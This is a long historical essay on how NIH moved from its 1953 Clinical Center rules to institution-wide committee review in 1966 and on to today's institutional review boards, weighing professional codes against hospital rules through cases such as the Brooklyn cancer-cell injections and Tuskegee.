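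Murtaugh told Frankel that the lack of "any written guidelines" on experimental drugs and procedures for sick patients had become intolerable, as new drugs and surgery made more drastic experiments possible. But the 1953 rules already covered nonstandard procedures on patients. Murtaugh may have meant that the rules weren't detailed enough, or perhaps investigators had invoked the rule for patients so rarely that a senior official had forgotten it. NIH revised the 1953 rules in July 1966.

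## Professional codes or hospital rules: the dispute within NIH

For several years before NIH revised its rules in 1966, its officials, advisers and lawyers disagreed about whether professions or institutions should write the rules for experimenters. Under profession-based ethics, doctors follow their medical association's code wherever they work, because they belong to the profession. Place-based ethics applies an institution's rules to everyone who does research on its premises, including chemists and psychologists, but only while they work there.

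The 1953 policy invoked both hospital rules and professional codes. Its first sentence required investigators to conform to "standards and principles of legal, ethical and administrative propriety" established by the NIH Director. It also required staff to observe the rules of "the appropriate national professional organization", which for most of the doctors would have meant the American Medical Association. The drafters did not say which rules would take precedence if the two conflicted.

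Perhaps the drafters expected little conflict, because the order covered only professional rules about "the professional man and his patient". A normal volunteer was nobody's patient, and a physiologist had no patients, so in those cases the Director's standards governed. The drafters also put the physiologist under a physician's authority, so the hospital was in effect using the medical profession's control over doctors to control everyone who worked with them.

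### Why researchers could live with hospital rules

The Office of NIH History's *Laura Stark*, a profile of the sociologist's project, describes scientists, lawyers and administrators as "warring" inside NIH in the years when they wrote the rules. But they did not divide neatly into administrators who wanted hospital rules and doctors who wanted their own codes. The Medical Board wrote the 1953 rules, and the institutes' own nominees held most of its votes.

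In "An Ethics of Place", a chapter of *Behind Closed Doors*, Stark (2011) explains that group consideration could accommodate the "tremendous incoherence" of the institutes and let researchers keep the professional discretion they were used to. The first advantage is clear from the studies. A written limit on danger that suited a cancer ward would have been absurd for volunteers on a diet of skim milk, but both wards could follow the same procedure of asking colleagues first.

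The second advantage helps explain why researchers who disliked review could tolerate it. They only had to explain themselves to a committee of colleagues who did similar work, whereas a detailed code would have specified what they could do. Stark also argues that NIH designed group review so that researchers could avoid consent documents, which they kept opposing even after Congress made consent compulsory for tests of new drugs in 1962. That can't be the full explanation, since the 1953 rules required a signature for unusually hazardous procedures.

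Stark argues more broadly that moral authority moved from the professions to the state, and from ethical principles to procedures. In the 1950s the first move was only partial, because committee members were still doctors judging doctors, although they now did so as NIH staff. *Stark's New Book Reviewed in January Issue of Science* (Drake, 2012) quotes the *Science* reviewer, who found it ironic that review began as a way to protect research.

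### The code that NIH could not write

For extramural research, NIH relied almost completely on the professions. Panels of scientists judged the scientific merit of each grant application, and an advisory council then considered how well it fitted the institute's mission. Neither had to apply any particular ethical principles. Donald Chalkley, an NIH official who dealt with grantee institutions, told Frankel that the panels and councils relied on their members' experience and judgment, and that nearly all the members had subscribed to a professional code or belonged to a profession that had one. Once NIH approved a project, the investigator and the institution were responsible for it for up to seven years.

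In the late 1950s NIH considered adopting the Nuremberg Code, or something like it, and gave up. Chalkley blamed the difficulty of writing a single code that would cover all biomedical experiments "with equal adequacy and equal flexibility". This is plausible, since Nuremberg's first principle would have ended research on children. In 1959 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist and the profession's sternest critic, wrote that it was immoral to carry out dangerous experiments without the subject's knowledge and permission, but also that most rules for experiments on people would probably do more harm than good.

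NIH therefore let investigators follow their own ethical standards and those of their institutions, which was reasonable if the institutions had standards. In January 1960 NIH gave Boston University's Law-Medicine Research Institute a three-year grant to find out what researchers were doing. In 1962 the institute wrote to 86 departments of medicine, and 52 replied. Nine said they had a document setting out procedures for clinical research, and five more were writing one or favoured having one. The institute's staff read the nine documents and found that only two applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms for research.

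The true share was probably lower than two in 52, because a department with a good procedure had more reason to answer. A department without a document may still have treated its subjects well, and the survey could not rule that out. But the result weakened the case for expecting institutions to write rules without outside pressure. It weakened the case for relying on the professions almost as much, since the AMA had had rules on experiments for sixteen years and few departments had turned them into a routine that a new doctor could follow.

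Shannon recalled a surgeon at a university hospital who transplanted an animal's kidney into a human being. The transplant failed, and Shannon thought it had never had a real chance of helping the patient or teaching anyone anything. Shannon was most upset that the surgeon had not discussed the plan with anyone else at the medical school or the university. The surgeon was presumably a full member of the medical profession, but membership did not require him to consult a colleague first.

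### Livingston's report and Shannon's answer

In late 1963 Shannon started an inquiry into how institutions cleared such experiments and what controls would suit them. Robert Livingston, an official in the NIH division that supported clinical research centres, led the inquiry and reported in November 1964.

Livingston's description of the problem could have introduced an argument for federal rules. He said that clinical research had no generally accepted professional code and that its legal status was ambiguous. Institutions differed conspicuously in what they considered acceptable. More investigators were doing riskier research on more people, so accidents were increasingly likely, and NIH would bear some of the consequences.

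But Livingston concluded that NIH should not write the rules. He thought that NIH could not shape the education from which doctors got their ethics, and that any code it issued would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" research. He wanted a nonfederal body to develop any general guidelines. The advisers he had called together in July recommended that NIH collect more facts about research practice, consider advising grantees who asked for help, mark applications involving human subjects for special attention, and encourage a professional group to write a statement of principles. Murtaugh, the NIH planning chief, recalled that it was very hard to get this small group to agree that NIH needed to do anything.

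Livingston's fear was reasonable. By 1970 NIH provided about 53 per cent of federal support for medical research, and a funder that large cannot easily make suggestions without researchers treating them as requirements. If NIH had written a clumsy rule about withholding treatment, for example, laboratories across the country might have dropped good studies rather than risk their grants. A professional group could have published the same rule and corrected it later with less damage.

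The weakness in Livingston's position is that he wanted to give the job to professions that, on his own evidence, had not yet done it to general satisfaction. A better code would not have been enough either. After the World Medical Association, an international doctors' body, issued the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, somebody at each hospital still had to check each experiment against it before the experiment began.

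Shannon told Frankel in 1971 that he had found this part of the report "wholly unsatisfactory", because it amounted to telling him that what scientists did inside their own institutions was none of the Public Health Service's business. His letter to the Surgeon General in January 1965 had been much milder. He agreed in principle with all four recommendations and urged quick action on the statement of principles, but he wanted a different author for it. He thought that to win general acceptance, the statement should probably come from a group representing "the whole ethical, moral and legal interests of society", of which doctors were only a part.

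Shannon may have hardened his account in hindsight, or he may have been polite in 1965. In both versions, he objected that a statement of principles, whoever wrote it, gave administrators nothing specific to do. He wanted NIH to make sure that each institution had some mechanism for reviewing experiments.

In September 1965 Shannon explained why to the National Advisory Health Council, which advised on broad health policy. Traditional medical ethics relied on the doctor's intention to help the patient. When a doctor experiments to gain knowledge, he argued, the patient's good is no longer the only aim, and the doctor may not be able to judge the plan objectively, so colleagues should discuss it beforehand. This was quite a change from 1953, when NIH officials had kept committees away from patients out of respect for the doctor-patient relationship.

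Like Livingston, Shannon distrusted codes. He told the council that the existing ones fitted only the circumstances they were written for, and the council agreed. Dael Wolfle, one of its members, thought that national rules would be either so vague that everyone had to interpret them or so specific that they tried to cover every kind of study. Hardly anyone in the argument wanted a detailed federal code, but Shannon and Livingston disagreed about whether the government could insist that someone at the institution review the experiment.

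### Terry's trust and the lawyers' doubts

According to Stark, Luther Terry, the Surgeon General until 1965, insisted that NIH-funded scientists were not the sort to make ethical mistakes, because they had passed an unassailable peer review. The government's lawyers rejected this. In July 1965, one of them complained about Terry's "glowing assurance of integrity and ethics of grantees" and added, "Too much has and can happen."

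Terry's argument was weak even if the scientists were as good as he believed. The peer reviewers had no ethical standard to apply, and a scientist who designs excellent experiments may still be careless about asking permission.

Stark suspects that the lawyers had a particular scandal in mind. In 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, and Emanuel Mandel, director of medicine at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, injected cancer cells into patients at the hospital. They told the patients that the procedure was experimental but not that the injections contained cancer cells. Public Health Service grants helped pay for the work, so it was the kind of vetted project that Terry was vouching for.

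Stark calls Terry "defiant", which may be a little harsh. Frankel records that Terry and Shannon decided together to take the question to the advisory council. ACHRE found that Senator Jacob Javits had also been pressing Terry, because the consent rule in the 1962 drug law did not cover research without drugs. In 1971 Terry recalled that officials had worried about the government's responsibility if it had no policy. He could have trusted the scientists and still wanted a policy in case he was wrong about a few of them.

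The lawyers had a financial motive. When a lawsuit followed the Brooklyn injections, the hospital demanded that the Public Health Service take over its defence. The Service refused, and the case ended in a settlement, but another hospital's demand might have succeeded. Stark reads NIH's later leadership on human subjects partly as an effort to direct lawsuits away from NIH and towards the institutions where the research took place.

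They also had a better argument, based on rights. In October 1965 Rourke, then still a government lawyer, wrote to William Stewart, Terry's successor, that only "the individual with all his ignorance, superstitions and foibles" could decide whether to take part in research, and that he needed no reason for his decision. A doctor of perfect character has no more right to make that choice for someone than a careless one, so Terry's assurances about character were irrelevant. By the same argument, a committee of colleagues can judge a plan safe and sensible but cannot agree to it on the subject's behalf.

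Stewart accepted the lawyers' plan to make grantee institutions answer for the treatment of subjects, and it became policy in February 1966.

### The psychologists write their own rules

The same year, the board of the American Psychological Association (APA) appointed a committee to write ethical standards for psychological research. Psychologists were better prepared to try this than members of most other professions. *Ethical Dilemmas Encountered by Members of the American Psychological Association* (Pope and Vetter, 2015) describes how the APA went 60 years without a formal code. Its ethics committee, which had handled complaints informally since 1938, decided in 1947 that the unwritten code was "tenuous, elusive, and unsatisfactory".

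More than 500 professional and business associations had written their codes by having senior members read other people's codes, think about them and send round a draft. Nicholas Hobbs, a psychologist who helped plan the American Psychological Association's (APA) first code, called this the "armchair approach". The APA instead asked its members to describe real situations in which they had faced an ethical decision, and built its code, approved in 1952, from the answers. The idea was that people doing the work would notice problems that a committee of senior members would miss, and would be more loyal to rules they had helped to make.

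The 1966 committee followed this method, conducting a pilot survey and two large mail surveys of the membership. In 1973 the APA published the resulting *Ethical Principles in the Conduct of Research with Human Participants*, which had six authors, including M. Brewster Smith.

This was professional self-government near its best, and it answers part of the case against codes. Shannon thought that a code fitted only the circumstances in which it was written, but the psychologists collected the circumstances before writing theirs. Their survey could also reveal doubtful practices that nobody had submitted for review, whereas NIH's committees saw only the plans that reached them.

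The APA's survey method was slow, however, and depended on who answered. Only about 15 per cent of members had replied to the survey behind the original code. The book appeared seven years after the research committee was appointed. The APA also spent nine years in the 1970s trying to revise what its general code said about confidentiality, but could not agree on a new text and kept the old one. NIH had needed only about a year to notice that its rules for normal volunteers were too loose and to tighten them.

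Enforcement was a bigger problem. A professional association usually learns of misconduct when someone complains. Pope and Vetter later asked a random sample of 1,319 APA members to describe incidents that had troubled them, and 679 replied. Confidentiality came up most often, in 18 per cent of the incidents, yet it was the main issue in only 2 per cent of the ethics committee's active cases in 1990. Not every troubling incident is a violation, but a ninefold gap suggests that complaints are a poor guide to the problems that occur. They are probably a worse guide in research, because a subject whom a psychologist has successfully deceived may never learn that there was a reason to complain.

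### Which rules would have worked in Brooklyn?

The cancer injections test both positions well because the two doctors worked for different institutions. Strict rules at Sloan-Kettering might have stopped Southam from injecting patients there, but he did it at a hospital in Brooklyn, where his professional duties still applied. On this point profession-based ethics looks better, and its advantage grows as researchers move between institutions more often.

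Rules at the Brooklyn hospital would have covered both men while they were on the premises. But Mandel was the hospital's director of medicine and a partner in the experiment. If the hospital had had a rule like NIH's in 1953, which left the decision to a director, he might well have decided on his own experiment without independent review.

The profession also responded poorly afterwards. New York's Board of Regents, a state body, found the two doctors guilty of unprofessional conduct, censured them and put them on probation. Southam's fellow cancer researchers elected him vice-president of the American Association for Cancer Research in 1967, and he became its president the following year. The association was a scientific society, not a disciplinary body, and its members may have thought he had suffered enough. Still, it is hard to imagine them expelling him. A professional code depends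 on members being willing to discipline a respected colleague, and in this case the state had to do it.

Site rules have the opposite problem, because an institution may enforce them energetically but for its own reasons. A hospital that worries about lawsuits will take most care where a subject is likely to sue, and the prisoners whom NIH infected with a monkey virus could not easily have sued. Site rules also differ between hospitals, as Livingston had noticed, so a study that two hospitals run together may be acceptable in one and forbidden in the other. This is tolerable if the difference reflects local knowledge, such as which hospital has the better emergency staff, but much less so if one hospital is more lenient because it wants the grant more.

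Professional rules matter most when the institution itself wants the experimenter to do something wrong, because then nobody else on the premises is likely to object. *The ethics of interrogation and the American Psychological Association*, a critique of the APA's policy on psychologists in military detention centres, argues that no American university's review board would allow an experiment resembling the conditions at Guantánamo. Such boards have no say over a military prison, which left the psychologists' own code as the safeguard there. According to the critique, the APA had by then weakened the code's clauses on research, leaving more room to deceive subjects and to dispense with their informed consent. The critics were campaigning against the policy and chose their evidence accordingly, but a profession can loosen a code that its members find inconvenient, just as a hospital can loosen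 its rules.

The government never made institutions choose between the two sets of rules. DHEW, NIH's parent department, later gave them a guide to the federal policy. The guide deals mainly with assurances, consent forms and enforcement, and its last attachment lists codes and statements of principles. According to Frankel, an institution did not have to adopt any particular one.

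## How committee review spread to every federally funded institution

Until 1966, NIH required committee review of hazardous experiments in its own hospital but not in the universities and hospitals that it paid to do research. The injections of cancer cells at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn made this difference hard to defend, because the Public Health Service had helped pay for them but had no procedure that would have alerted it.

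### The Brooklyn injections and the fear of lawsuits

Chester Southam had been studying how the body fights foreign cancer cells since 1953. According to *Back to WHAT?*, an article about research ethics in pandemics, he had already injected such cells into about 300 patients with widespread cancer and 300 healthy inmates of the Ohio State Penitentiary. The prisoners rejected the cells within four to six weeks, while the cancer patients took between six weeks and three months. The slower response might have come from the cancer itself or from being very ill. To find out which, Southam needed people who were very ill with something else, and a hospital for chronic diseases had many such patients.

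Southam had good reason to expect that the Brooklyn patients would eventually reject the cells, but he was trying to find out how quickly. Neither he nor Mandel asked them for written consent. Edgar and Rothman (1995), in *Future Challenges to the Ethics of Human Experimentation*, describe the patients as senile and debilitated, so even a full explanation might not have been enough. By 1963 Southam could also point to some 600 earlier subjects. At the Clinical Center, a record like that had led investigators to stop considering a procedure unusual.

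Frankel notes that the lawsuit over the injections, *Fink v. Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital*, ended in a settlement and so set no precedent on whether a funder is liable for what its grantees do. Edward Rourke, the government lawyer, wrote in October 1965 that the Service needed above all to define how far its responsibility went. At a meeting of the National Advisory Health Council the previous month, a participant worried that if the case came to court, the Service would "look pretty bad" because it had no way even to know that its money was creating such a problem.

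The Service could reduce its risk of paying damages by keeping its distance from the experiments, but it might then look negligent for not asking about them. It could ease both worries by requiring each institution to review its own experiments and checking only that the institution had a way to do so.

Before requiring committee review, NIH tried a narrower measure. In March 1965, the council that advised the National Heart Institute adopted special rules for hazardous proposals. The applicant or its institution had to send a statement accepting responsibility for the procedure, and the Institute decided whether to withhold the money until the statement arrived. In July, an NIH committee adopted the same principles for the other institutes as a stopgap. The rules established who was responsible but did not require anyone to review the experiment.

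### From Shannon's draft to Stewart's order

Shannon brought a draft resolution to the Council's September meeting. The next day, at William Stewart's confirmation hearing as Surgeon General, Senator Javits asked Stewart what the Service was doing about patients' consent to experiments. Stewart sent him the draft in October, and its text is in the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nomination* (1965).

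The draft restated Shannon's argument that doctors who experiment to gain knowledge should not be the only judges of their plans. It called for review by the investigator's peers in every institution that did research on people, whoever funded it. The only penalty for lacking such review was mild, since the government would treat its presence or absence as one sign among others of a project's quality. The draft did not mention consent, which Javits had asked about.

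Council members took the draft home to discuss at their own institutions, and on December 3, 1965 they passed a narrower but much stricter resolution. It covered only research supported by the Service, which was to provide that support "only if" the investigator's institutional associates had first reviewed the research, including how the investigator would obtain consent. The Council gave up a principle for all of American medicine in exchange for a rule the Service could enforce, since the Service could refuse a grant but could not shut down a laboratory that took none of its money.

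Stewart accepted the resolution and put it into effect on February 8, 1966. Stewart (1966) told grantees in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* that the Service would not award, renew or continue a grant for clinical research on people unless the application described a committee of the investigator's associates and how it would review the plan beforehand. The committee had to independently assess the subjects' rights and welfare, the methods of obtaining consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits.

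Under the new order, committees reviewed experiments without anyone first having to decide whether they were unusually hazardous. Shannon had good reason to drop that step, because he had learned at the Clinical Center how often investigators decided their own procedures were safe, but the surviving accounts do not record him making the connection.

Stewart left almost everything else open. He did not say how many people should sit on a committee or whether any should come from outside, and he did not define risk, welfare or informed consent. According to Stark, he told university administrators that their own "wisdom and sound professional judgment" would determine what these terms meant.

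### One promise for the whole institution

The February order required every grant application to come with an assurance, a written promise to review research on people in a stated way. Many institutions misunderstood and sent one assurance for the whole institution, which an NIH official in April called the most frequent mistake. On July 1, 1966, Stewart made institution-wide assurances the requirement. From November 1, the Service would not consider an application for research on people unless it had approved an assurance covering the applicant's whole institution.

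This saved paperwork. John Sherman, NIH's deputy director, told Frankel that NIH officials also hoped a single promise would lead institutions to review projects that the Service did not fund. Shannon might then get some of what his draft had asked for, even though he lacked the power to require it.

Stewart's July revision also extended the policy beyond research to training and demonstration projects. Committee members could have no vested interest in the project they were reviewing, and as a group they needed relevant skills besides scientific ones. The institution had to keep records of the committee's decisions and evidence of the subjects' consent.

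Suppose a university professor applied in 1967 for money to test a heart drug. The university would already have told the Public Health Service who sat on its committee and how it would ensure that investigators followed the committee's advice. The committee might review the professor's plan before the application went in or after the award, but in any case before the first subject received the drug. NIH's own panels would judge the science and could still recommend against the grant if the dangers seemed too serious. If the professor later wanted to raise the dose, the university was supposed to notice, because its assurance included a promise to watch for changes in the plan, which the 1953 rules had not required.

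Nobody expected the university to watch very closely. Eugene Confrey, who ran NIH's Division of Research Grants, defended the policy at a meeting in Paris in October 1967. In *PHS Grant-Supported Research With Human Subjects*, he called "surveillance" an unfortunate word and hoped for "advice, counsel, and mutual respect" rather than policing.

The July text was also unclear about how much power the committee had. In one place Stewart required "group review and decision", which suggests that a committee could forbid an experiment. In another he asked how the institution would ensure that people followed the committee's "advice". A dean who wanted to overrule a committee could have found some support in the word "advice", but would have had trouble reconciling this with what the university had promised.

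### Surveys, deception and electric shocks

Some social scientists objected that the policy would interfere with their work. Mordecai Gordon, who helped administer it, recalled that they asked how they could learn about people without asking very personal questions. Many social psychology experiments also depended on deceiving subjects, who could not give informed consent to being deceived.

Stark argues that officials meant the rules to cover social research from the outset, because people were already worried about their privacy and many psychological tests turned out to favour white middle-class respondents. She disagrees with critics of review boards, who often say that the government wrote its rules for medicine and later stretched them to cover interviews and questionnaires. In September 1965, Congressman Cornelius Gallagher had complained to the Surgeon General about personality tests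 in federally funded research.

The July wording supports Stark's account more clearly than the February wording does. The February order referred to "clinical research and investigation involving human beings", which a sociologist might reasonably have read as a rule for doctors. In July Stewart changed this to all investigations involving human subjects, "including clinical research". On December 12, 1966, he stated explicitly that the policy covered the behavioural and social sciences, and called this a clarification.

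The clarification set different levels of protection depending on what the investigator did to people. Surgery, drugs, hard exercise and psychologically harmful activities needed thorough review and continuing attention. For tests and surveys that only collected information, the main concerns were voluntary participation, confidentiality and possible misuse of the findings. Some of these studies could go ahead without fully informed consent, or even without the subject's knowledge, if the institution documented the reasons. Experiments meant to change people, such as studies of learning, were acceptable if the effects were clearly harmless.

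Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s show how much the December text left to the committee. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) describes how Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning and instructed them to give another person, who was actually working with him, stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. Many volunteers went up to the 450-volt switch, visibly distressed. One committee could have seen this as a study of learning with a passing effect and allowed it, while another might have called it psychologically harmful and asked for major changes.

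### More than a thousand assurances

Institutions complied quickly. The Service made about 32,000 grants to some 3,000 grantees in the 1966 fiscal year, and by July 1967 more than 1,000 of the grantees with projects involving people had sent in assurances. Confrey reported that no institution had refused. When an assurance was incomplete or unacceptable, his staff kept writing to the institution until it fixed the problem. He admitted that grantees might be keeping quiet to avoid risking their funding.

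The Service applied the same rules to research it funded abroad. Weaker rules would have implied that the United States cared less about foreigners' welfare, but applying the same rules could look like interference with foreign governments. Confrey found that people in hierarchical organisations had trouble understanding why a committee of colleagues should have authority over a decision.

By 1968 officials had revised the policy so often that one of them called it "almost incoherent". A task force rewrote it, and the new version came out on May 1, 1969. The 1966 order had required committees to consider "potential medical benefits", but healthy volunteers usually get none. Read literally, the order left committees with nothing to weigh against even a small risk to these volunteers. Most of the 1969 changes were procedural, but the new version also allowed committees to count other benefits,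 and to let an informed person accept a risk solely for the sake of the knowledge gained.

The task force also described consent in more detail, saying that subjects had to receive a fair explanation of the procedures, dangers and purpose, and could withdraw at any time. Institutions again had to certify that they had reviewed each application, a requirement the Service had dropped in 1967 after some institutions complained. According to Schneider, committees had to include non-scientists from 1969 and consider community standards from 1971.

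In April 1971, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW), to which the Public Health Service belonged, adopted a similar policy for all its grants and contracts that put people at risk. The policy listed the elements of informed consent and normally required a signature. A committee could accept less than full written consent, but the further it departed from that standard, the more thoroughly it had to document its reasons.

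### Beecher's article came second

Henry Beecher's article "Ethics and Clinical Research" appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on June 16, 1966, four months after Stewart's first order. Beecher, the Harvard anaesthetist, had collected 50 published studies he considered unethical or questionable, and the article described 22 of them. In some, doctors threaded tubes into the hearts of patients who had little to gain, and in others they tested new drugs on patients who had clearly not consented. Beecher blamed thoughtlessness more than deliberate disregard for patients, but wrote that hundreds of people had not known they were in an experiment.

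Shannon started his inquiry into experiments at grantee institutions in late 1963, and the Heart Institute had its own procedure by March 1965. A talk that Beecher gave in 1965 may well have added to the pressure, but these dates count against Schneider's claim, based on that talk, that the 1966 order was "the direct result" of Beecher's exposé. Beecher also proposed a quite different solution. He wanted journal editors to refuse to publish studies whose authors had not obtained consent or weighed the risks properly, which would have punished investigators only after they had finished with their subjects.

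The article probably had more influence later. White says the alarm it caused, along with other scandals, moved Congress to act in 1974, and the timing is at least consistent with that.

### Why NIH made institutions do the reviewing

Edgar and Rothman offer a broader version of the scandal explanation, in which NIH officials saw the public anger over thalidomide, the Brooklyn injections and the distribution of LSD at Harvard, and acted first so that Congress would not cut research funding. They also list Beecher's article, although it came too late to have influenced the first order. The Brooklyn case is the most likely influence, because Council members discussed it at the meeting where Shannon presented his draft.

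Murtaugh, the NIH planning chief, agreed that the Brooklyn scandal had shown officials that their procedures were inadequate. But he told Frankel that the "basic force" was their own recognition that experiments were becoming more drastic. Officials have an obvious reason to prefer this version, in which they acted from foresight rather than fear. Still, scandal is a better explanation for when NIH acted than for why it chose committees. NIH could have responded to Brooklyn with a consent form, much as Congress had responded to thalidomide with a law on drug testing and consent.

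Shannon's aims help explain the committees. He told the Council that keeping the government out of trouble was "a minor" part of the Service's responsibility, and that he was looking for a way to make institutions more aware of the problem without immobilising them. The draft resolution is good evidence that he meant it, because it asked for review of research that the Service did not fund. He would have had no reason to ask for that if he had cared only about lawsuits against the Service.

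Stark, who emphasises the lawyers' role, argues that Stewart's 1966 memos set up local committees in order to "draw responsibility away from NIH", although the government could have created a central authority instead. Stewart's letter to Javits supports her argument, since he wrote that awarding a grant did not transfer responsibility for patients to the agency. Her argument would also explain why Stewart defined so little. If the main aim was to establish that someone else had made the decision, it mattered more whether the institution had followed a procedure than what it had decided.

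NIH officials also explained local review by saying that Washington could not do the job. Confrey said it was "infeasible" for the government to watch over tens of thousands of grants and contracts, and doubted that it would be proper. But in 1970 NIH awarded about 11,000 research grants, of which Frankel reports that slightly over 30 per cent, or roughly 3,500, involved human subjects. Panels of scientists were already reading those applications one by one, and by October 1965 NIH had told them to look with special care at projects that exposed people to unusual risk. NIH could have added a few lawyers and lay members to the panels and had them approve or reject each project on ethical grounds.

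So NIH could probably have reviewed experiments centrally before they began, and it chose not to. This supports Stark's argument, but NIH had reasonable grounds for the choice. A panel in Bethesda could not have checked whether a hospital had enough nurses on the ward at night, or monitored an experiment once it had started. NIH also had a long tradition of giving grants with few conditions, and Shannon preferred that restrictions come from a council of outside professionals rather than from "federal bureaucrats".

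The policy still left some responsibility with the Service. Before 1966, the Service could say that it knew nothing about how its grantees treated people, but under the policy it read and approved their procedures and kept the right to refuse a dangerous project. If avoiding blame had been the only aim, the Heart Institute's signed statement might have been a better choice. The lawyers' worries probably explain why the institutions had to make written promises and why Stewart left them so much discretion, while the insistence that colleagues review every study owes more to Shannon.

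Edgar and Rothman add that local review was the least intrusive way to calm the public. In the 1960s, its designers made two assumptions that later became harder to make: that research money was plentiful, so delaying one project would do little harm, and that scientists in university hospitals would put good science and their subjects ahead of their institution's finances.

### Tuskegee and the federal regulations

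On July 25, 1972, the *Washington Star* published Jean Heller's report on a study of untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The Public Health Service had started the study in 1932 with 399 men who had syphilis and 201 who did not. It offered them free examinations, meals and burial insurance, but never obtained their informed consent. Penicillin was an effective cure by 1945, but the Service left the men untreated because it decided that the data were too important to lose.

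White notes that the Service last reviewed the Tuskegee study in 1969 and again decided to continue it. That same year, the Service gave universities its most detailed instructions yet on protecting research subjects. Its policy covered grants and awards, so no university committee had to approve Tuskegee, which was the Service's own study. The 1969 decision is also a warning that review alone may not protect subjects, because the reviewers concluded that the knowledge was worth more than the men's treatment.

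After the public outcry, DHEW turned its policy into regulations on May 30, 1974. In July Congress passed the National Research Act, which gave the committees a statutory basis and the name institutional review boards. The act also created a national commission to work out the ethical principles behind the rules. The commission's Belmont Report, which the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) dates to 1979 and White to 1978, named three principles. Respect for persons requires investigators to let people decide for themselves and to protect those who cannot. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the best balance of benefit and harm. Justice, which Tuskegee had made hard to ignore, concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

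The commission also distinguished research, which aims to produce general knowledge, from medical practice, which aims only to help a particular patient. A doctor who tries something new on a patient is not necessarily doing research, though the commission thought major innovations should soon go through a formal study.

In response, the Department of Health and Human Services (DHEW's successor) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, revised their regulations in 1981. In 1991, sixteen federal agencies adopted the department's core rules as the *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, usually known as the Common Rule. The latest major revision took effect in 2018. Consent forms must now begin with the key facts, many low-risk studies no longer need a yearly review, and most American studies run at several sites must rely on a single board.

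### How much of the Clinical Center survived

A reviewer of Stark's history of review boards calls the Clinical Research Committee the first ethics review board. According to New Books Network, her book traces features of today's boards to that committee. The table compares the original 1953 rules with the July 1966 policy and the current federal rules.

| | Clinical Center, 1953 | Public Health Service, July 1966 | Common Rule today |
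|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | NIH's own research in one hospital | Research, training and demonstration projects under the Service's grants | Research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund |
| Trigger | Departure from accepted practice, or unusual hazard | Any investigation involving human subjects | Research on people, apart from exempt categories |
| Members | Colleagues, in whatever number the institute chose | Associates with no vested interest in the project; outsiders optional | At least five, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution |
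| Consent | Oral explanation for everyone; signature for unusual hazard | Committee judges the method; institution keeps evidence | Listed elements, usually with a signature; board may waive some or all of them in certain cases |
| Authority | Committees advise; directors decide | Committee decides, but the text also calls this advice | Board approves or rejects; institution cannot overturn a rejection |
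| Sanction | None stated | No grant without an approved assurance | Board can suspend a study; agency can withdraw funding |

The Clinical Center supplied the basic idea that an investigator's colleagues should review an experiment before it begins, and can do so case by case without a detailed code. In both the 1953 and 1966 systems, the investigator kept the main responsibility for the research, and the reviewers worked at or for the same institution. Shannon ran both systems, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

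Some parts of the system did not come from the 1953 rules. The assurance looks much more like the Heart Institute's statement of responsibility than anything in those rules. NIH did not need a promise from its own hospital, because the directors could give it orders. Peer review was already familiar from the panels that had judged grant applications since the 1940s.

Review boards also gained the power to stop an experiment, and no one else at the institution can overrule a modern board's rejection. This change matters at least as much as the spread to other hospitals, because someone who wants a dangerous experiment to go ahead can no longer treat the committee's objections as optional advice.

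What triggers review has changed so much that on this point the Clinical Center was hardly a template. Today's rules reach much further into harmless research, since a sociologist with a simple questionnaire may at least have to show that it is exempt. But they leave out some treatment that the 1953 rules covered. Edgar and Rothman give the example of a surgeon who believes that the best treatment for Parkinson's disease is to burn part of the brain. If the surgeon wants only to help the patient and not to produce general knowledge, the federal rules do not require a board to review the operation, unless it uses something the FDA regulates, such as a new device. The Clinical Center in 1953 would have required group consideration of the same operation because it was nonstandard, regardless of the surgeon's purpose.

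## How review boards decide, and whether they protect people

Review boards can forbid an experiment, but Stark told Rubenstein that they approve about 95 per cent of studies with modifications and rarely approve or reject one outright. Most of a board's influence therefore comes from the changes it asks for.

In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 2,300 boards that were reviewing federally funded or regulated research in April 2021. Universities ran 56 per cent of them.

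### From application to approval

The investigator submits the protocol, the consent form and related papers, and someone decides how closely the board should review them. Some research, such as an anonymous survey, is exempt. A single experienced member may review a study that poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life or in a routine medical examination. Riskier studies go to a meeting of the full board, where a majority of the members must be present, including at least one non-scientist.

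Under federal guidance, investigators should not decide whether their own studies are exempt. This addresses much of what Shannon found wrong at the Clinical Center. Today the heart specialist in the earlier example would have to take the plan to a full board meeting, even if the specialist thought it was safe.

The board must determine that the investigator has kept the risks as low as possible, that subjects will know enough to decide whether to take part, and that the investigator has chosen them fairly, not just because they were easy to recruit. It reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and investigators must report changes to the plan before making them.

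A review board must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the institution, but it can vote when that person is absent. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may not help review it, except to answer questions.

### Stark's three boards

Stark sat in on the meetings of three university boards and recorded some of them, whereas most descriptions of boards come from surveys of their members or from researchers with a grievance. The boards had quite different members and did not consult one another, yet she was struck by how similarly they worked. Each member argued from their own field and tried to win over the rest, until the group reached a consensus. Stark attributes the similarity to the federal rules, which give every board much the same mix of people.

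Stark chose these boards from the better ones she had come across, partly because she felt uneasy about the judgments of a few others. The boards that let her record did so to improve. Her account is therefore better evidence of how a good board reasons than of how often boards reason well.

Federal rules require boards to consider risks and benefits but leave them to decide what those words mean in a given case. Stark found that boards do this using what she calls local precedents, rules of thumb taken from their own earlier decisions. This keeps each board consistent over time, but different boards can reach different decisions about similar studies. For example, a board that once let an investigator obtain spoken consent from farm workers who were afraid to sign anything may allow the same in the next study of farm workers, while a board that started with a different case may insist on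 signatures.

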